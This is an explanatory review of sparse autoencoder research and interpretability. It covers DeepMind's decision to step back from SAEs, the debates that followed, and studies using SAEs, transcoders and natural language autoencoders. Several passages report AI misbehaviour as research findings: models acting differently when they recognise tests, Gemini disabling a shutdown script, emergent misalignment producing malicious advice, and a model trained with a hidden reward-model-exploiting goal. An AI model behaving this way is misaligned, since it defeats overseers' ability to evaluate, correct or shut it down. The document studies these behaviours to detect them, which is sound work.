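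Training can change even the soft-frozen decoder more than its name suggests. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a feature perpendicular to it, training can move the latent to 0.8r + 0.6f. This is within the limit on how far the latent can move, yet it gives the latent a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The latent is a poor copy of the feature but far from random, so it isn't surprising that SAEs with soft-frozen decoders can be used to edit facts.

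The frozen encoder is harder to explain this way, because its latents respond to random directions, yet a single latent could still classify text with 64% accuracy on average. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some latents in a dictionary of more than 70,000 will match almost any concept by chance. The probing test picks the best latent, so a large dictionary can score well without having learned the concept. Noise also makes different SAEs look more alike. The trained SAE beat the frozen decoder by 0.03 at probing, which is below the threshold Chanin calculated for single runs of that test. His more precise version might have separated them clearly.

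All this suggests that the baseline results are stronger evidence against the measures than against the SAEs. But much of the evidence that newer dictionaries were better came from these same measures, so discounting them leaves less reason to think the dictionaries are good, even though it doesn't show that they are bad. The SAEs' losses to linear probes and prompting are unaffected, because those comparisons measured success on a task directly.

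Lamsiyah and colleagues add that random models and SAEs with random parts test different sources of apparent interpretability. Heap and colleagues' result matters most to someone who wants to know what a model has computed, since a readable latent may reflect only the text. It matters less to someone searching a dataset for flaws, who is interested in the text anyway. The results from frozen SAEs matter to both, because they raise the question of whether a fully trained dictionary was needed.

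Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone introducing a new design should train the three frozen versions on the same data, repeat the runs with several seeds, and report the gap on each measure separately. A large gap that is consistent across seeds would be better evidence that the design had learned something than a high score alone.

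## Why Google DeepMind stepped back and how researchers answered

Most of these checks came after Google DeepMind's interpretability team had cut back its SAE research. The team announced this on 26 March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which also reported Smith and colleagues' test on harmful requests. In December 2025, the team published a longer account of what it thought had gone wrong. Researchers inside and outside the company replied to both posts, and they disagreed partly about what SAEs were originally meant to do.

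### What the team gave up and what it kept

"For the moment", the team deprioritised "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves, but it kept SAEs in its toolkit. Smith and colleagues wrote that they weren't committing to giving up on SAEs and didn't think everyone should stop working on them. They still expected SAEs to help in some situations, especially in exploring mysterious failures in models, but no longer expected them to transform interpretability. They were equally doubtful about related methods such as transcoders and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary across several layers or models.

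The team planned to work instead on model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find what changed; model organisms of deception, which are models that researchers train to deceive in order to study them; and thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. It could imagine returning to SAEs if it found a particularly important and tractable research direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems with SAEs.

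Smith and colleagues also advised researchers who kept working on SAEs to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They thought a good project would involve finding out why a known fault happens, changing the training to fix it and checking that the fault has shrunk, as researchers did for absorption with the Matryoshka design. They also suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs, or for other clustering methods with similar effects, even if quality suffered.

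### How the team reached its decision

Smith and colleagues doubted that a definitive set of features exists, but many safety goals, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, might need only a decent approximation. They reasoned that SAEs should already let researchers do something new if they were eventually going to help with such goals. They would have been encouraged if an SAE method had beaten a simple baseline, or had come close while working in a clearly different way.

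Smith and colleagues' own test went badly, but they gave more weight to the overall pattern of results. Other groups had found that SAEs fell short at probing, unlearning and steering, and the few clear wins, such as suppressing regular expressions, involved simple concepts or contrived settings. Smith and colleagues saw some "signs of life" in unlearning for image-generating diffusion models, in auditing models and in suggesting hypotheses about labelled text. They wrote that no single failure meant much, since nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs best, but that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find good cases where they beat the baselines.

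Several failures can justify a decision that a single failure can't. Suppose, for illustration, that a transformative method would beat the baseline on half of all sensible tasks and a niche method on a tenth. The transformative method would lose on a given task with probability 0.5 and the niche method with probability 0.9, so one loss raises the odds that a method is niche by a factor of only 1.8. Four independent losses raise them by a factor of about 10.

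The failures weren't fully independent, because the harmful-request test, the probing tests on 113 datasets and AxBench all relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs. A flaw in those SAEs could have hurt the results in all three. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core tests on a Llama model, which makes it less likely that Gemma Scope alone caused the failures. The results are still good evidence that the SAEs of early 2025 were not transformative, but they are weaker evidence about SAEs in general.

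Neel Nanda, who led the team, explained his reasons in a discussion on X that Samuel Marks, first author of the SHIFT paper, copied into the post's comments. He cited the failed attempts on practical tasks, the flaws that were emerging (absorption, missing features and latents that often fail to activate when they should), and the scarcity of successes outside discovery. He acknowledged that it was awkward to announce the decision alongside an experiment that was only one of the reasons for it. Members of his team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

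Nanda himself gave it a fair amount of weight. He would have been happy with SAE probes that did slightly worse than linear ones, but he took a major gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Some of the detailed results are milder. Smith and colleagues reported that sparse probes with five or more latents largely closed the gap, although they still transferred less well to data from a shifted distribution.

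Smith and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the problem they had found was fixable, and wrote that it is extremely hard to distinguish fundamental issues from fixable ones. Better training might help if the SAEs had learned the relevant concepts badly, but not if even a perfect SAE would lose to a linear probe on this task. They guessed that several causes were at work. This uncertainty hardly affects which detector to choose today, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to keep improving SAEs, and it was a good reason to make the decision provisional.

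### The December 2025 case study

The team had also lowered its ambitions for the field. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". Nanda had previously seen a low chance that the field would be hugely important, but now saw a high chance that it would be moderately important. He wanted tools that could find deceptive models with moderate reliability, for use alongside other safeguards.

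In December, the team made this its official approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. Each project should have a real goal, called its "North Star", and a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is much like a downstream task, except that researchers must also explain why success on it would matter. They should try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only when the simple ones fail.

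SAEs are the main case study. The team had taken them up as a possible route to an interpretable representation of any activation. Looking back on 2024, it didn't call the decision to try SAEs a mistake, but it wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors". It had measured its progress by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, and it thought it would have moved much faster with proxy tasks.

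In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team felt it had learned little about whether its original hope was realistic. Researchers had scaled SAEs to frontier models without anything breaking, and new designs had reduced the reconstruction error, but no one could say how small the error had to be. The team learned far more from testing sparse probes, because that test checked a prediction that could fail, and it mostly did. The post cites one partial exception, in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, but worse ones when the data was only in English.

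The Google DeepMind team still credited SAEs and cross-layer transcoders with revealing things inside models that researchers hadn't expected, and called SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery". For cases where researchers already know what they want to study, it recommended building a dataset for that purpose instead. It had deprioritised SAEs because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them, and it doubted that it could have confidently reached this conclusion from reconstruction plots.

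The last piece of evidence Nanda's team cited came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and unexpectedly found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action. A team led by Jack Lindsey computed a steering direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs didn't beat it. Nanda's team wrote that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept.

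The team pointed out a possible confound in the 8% figure. If the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it might have caused some of the bad behaviour. The team didn't think this had happened. Even if it had, it would affect how to interpret the figure more than it would help the case for SAEs.

### What makes a good proxy task

The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would convince researchers that they had made progress towards the real goal. This guards against mistaking a meaningless success for progress, but a task used to justify abandoning a method should also be one that a good version of the method would be likely to succeed on. The harmful-request test met this condition poorly because the linear probe's score was already almost perfect, which left sparse autoencoders little room to do better.

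Like reconstruction error, proxy tasks can mislead researchers who optimise for them too hard. The December post gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. The team therefore advised researchers to keep asking how success on a task might fail to reflect progress towards the goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

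Lindsey's team, which produced the December post's best example of a practical success, did not follow the strict version of this rule. According to the post, the team's members usually start with an interesting question and follow their curiosity, using SAE latents, probes and steering, until they understand what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The post allows for this kind of project, but advises most researchers to limit exploration to a set period, ideally about two weeks, and to drop the idea if they can't find a task that validates it.

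SAE research can still qualify under these rules. The team remained excited about using SAEs to look for evidence that a model is scheming, and it suggested auditing games as a proxy task. In these games, researchers try to uncover a goal that others have trained into a model. The team didn't accept lower reconstruction error as a proxy task because it saw no real goal that clearly corresponded to lower error.

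### What SAEs were supposed to achieve

Tom McGrath of Goodfire was one of the first to question the March decision, in the discussion that Marks copied. He was "a bit confused" by it, and thought the reason might be a difference of opinion about what fundamental SAE research is and what interpretability is for. He preferred the term "interpreter models" because he was attached to the end goal, not the details of the method. He was excited by unsupervised learning, which he called extremely powerful and "the only way to actually learn something new". Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* also calls the SAEs behind the company's steering demo "interpreter models".

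Nanda replied that the early hopes had been more ambitious. SAEs were supposed to find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break down everything in an activation. He agreed that finding the unexpected was still promising, but considered it a weaker claim on its own. His team had tested the other two hopes, and he thought that if SAEs had found a complete and crisp set of concepts, they should have done better at detecting harmful requests.

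Marks disagreed that the experiment had tested those claims. He wrote that sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones even if an SAE broke down activations perfectly into understandable latents. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He would have accepted a test in which a person reads the latents and decides which the classifier may use, as in SHIFT. He also thought interpretability researchers had shown bad judgement in choosing practical tasks. Nanda agreed that the choice could be substantially better and asked for suggestions.

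Marks then separated evidence against SAEs specifically, such as poor reconstruction and blurry latents, from evidence against interpretability as a whole. When a method that needs no understanding of a model's internals beats an SAE, he thought the result should mostly lower people's opinion of interpretability, since the task evidently didn't require it. He included linear probes among these methods when researchers use them only as classifiers. Similarly, in one auditing game, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline, which he thought mainly showed that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised.

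Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the March post, agreed with most of this. He had lowered his expectations of interpretability in general and had moved towards evaluating models and using their internals. On this reading, the March post may have been too critical of SAEs and not critical enough of the rest of the field. DeepMind partly accepted this in its December post, which applied the same demand for practical results to all interpretability research.

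Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had led DeepMind's work on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, no longer expected SAEs to discover the directions a model actually uses. He now grouped them with clustering and other unsupervised methods, which can give researchers a quick first understanding of a model or dataset but are inconsistent, with odd omissions and boundaries that people have to correct by hand. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, he wrote, a supervised method will probably give better results.

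He wasn't sure that SAEs were the best way to form a first hypothesis, either. An SAE takes a lot of work to set up and needs access to the model's activations, whereas a researcher can just read a model's outputs or vary its prompts. The December post describes a case where this was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. An SAE might have produced the same hypothesis, but with much more work.

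Marks was happy to think of SAEs as fancy clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms, because he had been using them that way. He hadn't realised how many people saw SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", the plan to make a model safe by listing and understanding everything it computes. He conceded that those people probably had to revise their views substantially. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

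### When no dataset can isolate the problem

Much of this discussion rested on the assumption that SAEs are most valuable for finding problems nobody anticipated. Marks thought that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability came from such discoveries. He saw more value in overseeing a model's thinking when researchers know which problem they are worried about but have no data that isolates it.

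His main example is a model that might answer questions by reporting either what it believes is correct or what the human asking believes is correct. Both methods give the same answer whenever the human knows the right one, so training examples from those questions can't distinguish them. The methods give different answers when the human is wrong, but then the human's labels are wrong too, so a linear probe trained on the human's labels can't learn the difference. Someone who could identify latents for the human's beliefs might be able to remove them and keep the rest, which is the idea behind SHIFT.

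This directly challenges DeepMind's advice to build a dataset whenever there is something clear to study. One commenter doubted that the problem would often arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. That may be right for gender bias in biographies, where deleting words worked well. Marks agreed that this success made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks, though he thought the conceptual argument still held. More effort seems less likely to produce reliable labels for questions that people can't answer.

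Test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 is a partial real example. Nanda's team wrote that it is very difficult to build tests realistic enough to fool such a model, partly because it can recognise text written by another language model. As Marks would expect, working with the model's internals solved a problem that better data might not have. But the direction that worked came from one pair of prompts, so the example supports using model internals, not SAEs in particular. A stronger case for SAEs would need a task where researchers can't write even one such pair.

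### Whether today's failures predict later ones

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had criticised mechanistic interpretability for years, thanked Nanda for the December post and noted that most people pivot quietly. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" for keeping the approach dominant for so long. *SAE vs. RepE* quotes an earlier article in which he suggested that SAEs might struggle because some concepts are spread too widely over a network, or because a model may not use a neat set of human concepts.

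Hendrycks was sceptical early. He left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research priorities, but doubting a field in general is different from predicting that one of its methods will lose to linear probes. *EIS XIII*, a May 2024 review of Anthropic's SAE research, came closer, warning that Anthropic had presented appealing examples without yet showing that SAEs were helpful and competitive for finding and fixing problems in models. Even if the failure was foreseeable, trying SAEs was not necessarily a mistake, because a method that will probably fail can still be worth trying if success would be valuable enough. Hendrycks's complaint is stronger as a criticism of the field for continuing to put so many people on the same unlikely method.

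Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, made almost the opposite objection. He was sceptical of choosing research by its expected impact, by comparative advantage and by whether it will pay off within ten years. He expected this approach to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. He later clarified that he saw ambitious interpretability as an attempt at science and pragmatic interpretability as engineering. He feared that the pragmatic work might mostly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

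Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March post, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the kind of incremental work Ngo was criticising. Ngo accepted that such work might reduce risk but thought this would take luck. The SAE example doesn't settle their disagreement, because Ngo could say that two years is far too short a trial for basic science, while Shah could say that the field learned more from a few practical tests than from many months of refining dictionaries.

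David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, also answered the December post, comparing the field's situation to an upheaval among glassmakers in 17th-century Murano. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that interpretability takes substantial resources, and that if researchers judge it against methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever beat those methods, whether or not it produced any understanding.

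DeepMind's team had anticipated some of this criticism. It agreed that undirected research might produce the most important breakthroughs and wanted some of the field to continue it, but said its own members disagreed about how much to do. It also thought curiosity-driven work was already overrepresented because researchers enjoy it so much. The team argued that proxy tasks can measure understanding directly. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people can predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop the deception, then try that change. This answers part of the complaint, since passing such a test requires a correct explanation and not just a higher score than a competing method.

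Marks and the DeepMind team both assumed that a promising method should already be useful for something, and they disagreed mainly about which tasks would show it. That assumption suits a tool for exploration much better than it suits a complete inventory of features, which may have little practical value until it is nearly finished. The fact that sparse autoencoders lost to a linear probe is therefore little evidence about whether someone could eventually complete such an inventory.

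Anyone who still wants the inventory will find it hard to show progress along the way. Reconstruction error is the obvious measure, and the December post cites its persistence as a reason for pessimism. Yet the same post argues that researchers should judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, not by that error. The team can reasonably ask for practical results before investing more of its own time, but people who expect the benefits only at the end will need other evidence that they are getting closer.

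## Where sparse autoencoders stayed in use

Google DeepMind's team cut back its research on SAEs but still recommended them for finding things nobody had thought to look for. The best evidence in favour of SAEs since then comes from this use. OpenAI and several university groups have continued to use SAEs, while Anthropic has moved to related methods and then to quite different ones.

### Known and unknown concepts

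Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the fullest case for using SAEs to find concepts that researchers can't name in advance. In some tasks the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting mentions of dogs, making a model less flattering or removing its knowledge of bioweapons. In others the researcher is looking for the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on headlines. SAEs had performed worse than simpler methods on the first kind of task, but Peng and colleagues argue that this is little reason to give up on them for the second. A linear probe needs labels for a concept and a prompt needs its name, so neither can easily produce a list of candidate concepts.

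"Unknown" here means only that a researcher may not know in advance how a concept affects the outcome. The concept itself can be familiar. For example, researchers know what surprise is, but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

The main evidence comes from a method that Rajiv Movva, joint first author of the position paper, and colleagues developed for generating hypotheses. They start with texts that each have a number attached, such as headlines with their click counts. A language model turns each headline into a single vector, and they train an SAE on these vectors. They select the latents that best predict clicks and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks.

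The method beat baselines that used prompting, topic models, counts of short word sequences, or selected coordinates of the original vectors. According to Peng and colleagues, the SAE version produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and raters found them more helpful. This is stronger support for SAEs than a collection of interesting latents would be, because the baseline that used the original vectors differed only in leaving out the SAE.

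A flawed latent can still be useful for generating hypotheses. If it leads a researcher to suspect that mentions of protests predict clicks, the researcher can label every headline for whether it mentions a protest and test the hypothesis on those labels instead of on the latent. The test has to use new data, because if a researcher tests 5,000 latents at the usual 5% significance level, about 250 will seem to predict clicks even if none do.

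Other groups have used the same approach to compare models. One found that a larger version of the open model OLMo 2 was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Movva and colleagues applied the approach to the human judgements that developers use to train chat models. They found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability.

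The division between known and unknown concepts explains the mixed results fairly well but not completely. Kantamneni and colleagues also found faults in datasets by using a linear probe, so a supervised method can sometimes reveal something unexpected. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may become competitive on known concepts, and that some researchers think the most important problems all involve known concepts. Their other main example of success, Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, used transcoders, which they count as SAEs for convenience.

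### OpenAI's search for the cause of emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to find out why it happens.

The OpenAI team first showed that the effect wasn't limited to code. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one area, such as health, law or car maintenance, and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

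To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on the 44 prompts before and after the harmful training and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents. After adjusting the steering strengths so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, they kept the ten latents that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting the same latents from the misaligned models made them behave better.

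The most powerful of the ten, which the team called the "toxic persona" latent, responded to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. In their account, later training that rewards bad car advice strengthens a malicious character, which makes both that advice and the character's other behavior more likely.

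The change in this latent's activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The latent's activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for insecure code. The latent also became more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding tasks and scored 0% on the same test. A developer could therefore use the latent as an early warning, at least for problems of this sort.

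The team already knew about the misalignment and had prompts that revealed it, so the original search didn't test whether the method could find an unknown problem. They therefore repeated the ranking using only the bad training data. The toxic-persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so a person reading the list might well have noticed them. The next step was to test which latents cause harmful behaviour, and the team didn't know how to do that without already knowing what behaviour to look for. They also called this a relatively easy case, since the training was short and narrow and the resulting behaviour was obvious.

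SAEs were central to this study, but the evidence that they beat simpler methods is limited. Wang and colleagues say they made progress more quickly with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions. Their account is useful because they tried both, but it isn't a timed comparison. Reading another model's output could also have suggested the persona explanation. When the team rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. GPT-4o doesn't write out such reasoning before it answers, so an SAE was more useful there.

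About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misalignment to 0.1% in a model that insecure code had made misaligned, and this remedy didn't require an SAE either.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reported similar results on four models with public weights. Harmful training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with a single latent made an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time. The team then searched a million web documents for text linked to these latents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These results make it less likely that OpenAI's finding was specific to GPT-4o or to one SAE.

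### Transcoders in place of SAEs

An SAE trained on the output of an MLP can suggest what that output contains, but not how the MLP computed it. Each latent in a transcoder, by contrast, links something in the MLP's input to something in its output.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two on the same layers of several small models. They also introduced a skip transcoder, which adds an ordinary linear map from input to output:

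$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

The sparse latents then don't have to reproduce the part of the MLP's work that is simply linear. With 32 active latents, the results were:

| Model | Detection score, SAE | Detection score, skip transcoder | Increase in prediction loss, SAE | Increase in prediction loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
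| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did better than SAEs in every comparison, both on the detection test of latents' descriptions and on prediction loss. Paulo and colleagues advised researchers to stop training SAEs on MLP outputs.

The skip connection seems to explain the lower prediction loss. Ordinary transcoders on Pythia-160M also had more interpretable latents than SAEs, but they damaged the model's predictions more, raising the loss by 1.23% with 32 active latents. The connection's linear map is not sparse, and the paper leaves its interpretation to future work, so part of the improvement comes from a component that nobody has explained. The detection score is also one of the automated measures that later did poorly in tests on random models. Transcoders and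 SAEs had similar absorption and did about equally well on sparse probing, so switching to transcoders wouldn't have reversed the SAEs' losses to linear probes.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares SAEs and transcoders on a network whose MLP activates only a few of its 8,192 units at a time, so the true features are known. An SAE with 8,192 latents could represent the true output directions exactly, but transcoders did better than SAEs on every measure at each level of sparsity. They also did better with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs.

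This is surprising because the transcoder's task is harder. The SAE receives the output and only needs to encode it sparsely, while the transcoder must predict from the input which units will be active and what they will add to the output. The extra difficulty probably helps. An SAE can reconstruct the output accurately with a wrong sparse code, but a wrong code is less likely to be predictable from the input. The result may not carry over fully to ordinary language models, whose MLPs aren't necessarily built from a few active units in this way.

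### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

On 27 March 2025, the day after DeepMind announced its change of direction, Anthropic published two papers based on transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing how a model arrives at its next token. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents were active on a prompt and how strongly each one influenced the others.

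The method uses a cross-layer transcoder. Its latents at one layer read from the residual stream and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. With $a^{\ell'}$ as the latent strengths at layer ℓ′, the rebuilt MLP output at layer ℓ is:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

For a given prompt, the researchers then build the graph as follows:

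1. They replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder and add an error term wherever the reconstruction is wrong, so that the activations match the original model's exactly.
2. They keep the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, as they were in the original model. Each latent's input is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error terms.
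3. They calculate each contribution by multiplying the strength of the earlier latent by the weight of its connection to the later one.
4. They remove the parts that have little effect on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. They group latents with similar meanings by hand, and test the resulting explanation by suppressing or strengthening those groups in the original model.

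Suppose a "Texas" latent gets 3 from a "Dallas" latent, 0.5 from a "state" latent and −0.5 from an error term. Its total input is 3, and the graph shows that nearly all of it came from "Dallas". An ordinary list of active latents would show that both were active, but not that "Dallas" had activated "Texas".

### What the graphs showed

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which then combined with latents for capitals to favour "Austin". Swapping the Texas latents for California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step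 reasoning.

In another case, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, and suppressing or replacing them there changed the ending. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word, so an unsupervised method had led them to a hypothesis they hadn't thought of, which they could then test on the model itself. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, perhaps because the transcoder had missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

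Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples from their successes. They say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Anthropic compared cross-layer transcoders with simpler ways of building a graph. The test used an 18-layer model and prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence. The largest cross-layer transcoder predicted the same next token as the original model for 50% of these prompts, and did better than separate transcoders for each layer. On a measure that rewards complete paths from input to output, the cross-layer version scored 0.61 and the separate transcoders 0.37. These comparisons don't measure how often someone could have reached the same explanation by varying the prompt.

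### Old faults and new ones

Attribution graphs have several of the same faults as SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, a clear case of splitting. They group latents by hand, which helps but takes a lot of work and may lose information. They also list absorption as a problem.

Reconstruction error also remains. The graph includes error terms that make its numbers add up but don't explain anything. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Claude refused, almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

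Keeping the attention patterns fixed also means that when the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that the model had marked B as the correct option, but not how it determined this. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

It is also hard to show that a graph describes the model's own computation. Changes to the transcoder-based copy and to the real model had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The cross-layer design may encourage some of these errors. If the model computes an answer in two steps, the transcoder needs latents for both to match it. But a latent that writes directly to a later layer could skip the middle step, which would make the code sparser and give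 the graph a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

Experiments on the real model reduce this risk but don't remove it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which changing a direction altered a model's answer through a route that had been inactive before the change, so the edit didn't show how the model normally reached its answer.

Despite these problems, the approach spread beyond Anthropic. Neuronpedia published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Transcoders have replaced SAEs in this work, but it still relies on a dictionary of sparse latents.

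### A model with a hidden goal

Discovery methods suit auditing because an auditor may not know what is wrong with a model. To create a test case, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's answers during training.

Lindsey and colleagues first trained the model on fictional research reports claiming that reward models have odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in every recipe. They then trained it to act on some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on others that appeared only in the reports, for example by ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. This suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models rather than a list of separate habits.

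Lindsey and colleagues then trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents on this model. In ordinary text, one latent was active almost only on passages about the fictional research. When they formatted 100 short questions and statements as chat messages, the latent was active on all of them, compared with only one without that format. The preferences had apparently become part of how the model represented its role as an assistant.

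Suppressing this and related latents reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In a conversation about law schools, it reduced the share of answers that ended by telling the user to call 911 about crimes from 42% to 6%, and the share that ended by encouraging them to vote from 56% to 0%. The chocolate habit depended less on these latents, because the model had also learned a direct tendency to mention chocolate whenever it discussed recipes.

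This is good evidence that transcoder latents can help explain a hidden goal, but the researchers already knew the goal and could look for latents related to it. They had also trained the transcoder on text that included the fictional reports, and an auditor with access to that text could search it directly instead of using the transcoder.

### Anthropic's newer tools

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced an autoencoder that replaces the sparse code with ordinary text, so that it produces written explanations of a model's activations directly (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Several of the researchers had worked on SAEs before, including Subhash Kantamneni, who led the comparison on 113 datasets, and Dan Mossing, a core contributor to OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment.

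A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One reads an activation h and writes a description z of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

One model describes an activation, and a second, AR, rebuilds the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the model under study and first train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance. The describing model is then rewarded for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction, and the explained variance rises to 60–80%.

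Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring text to SAEs. An SAE can describe an activation only as a combination of entries from a fixed dictionary, which may have gaps. Someone also has to work out what each latent means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says its researchers learned a great deal from SAEs and attribution graphs, but that these tools "don't speak for themselves".

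Anthropic used the new method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in other languages. The method also helped them find cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so, and unspoken reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos Preview. They checked these findings with steering, attribution graphs or inspection of the training data, so the sparse methods had at most a supporting role in this work.

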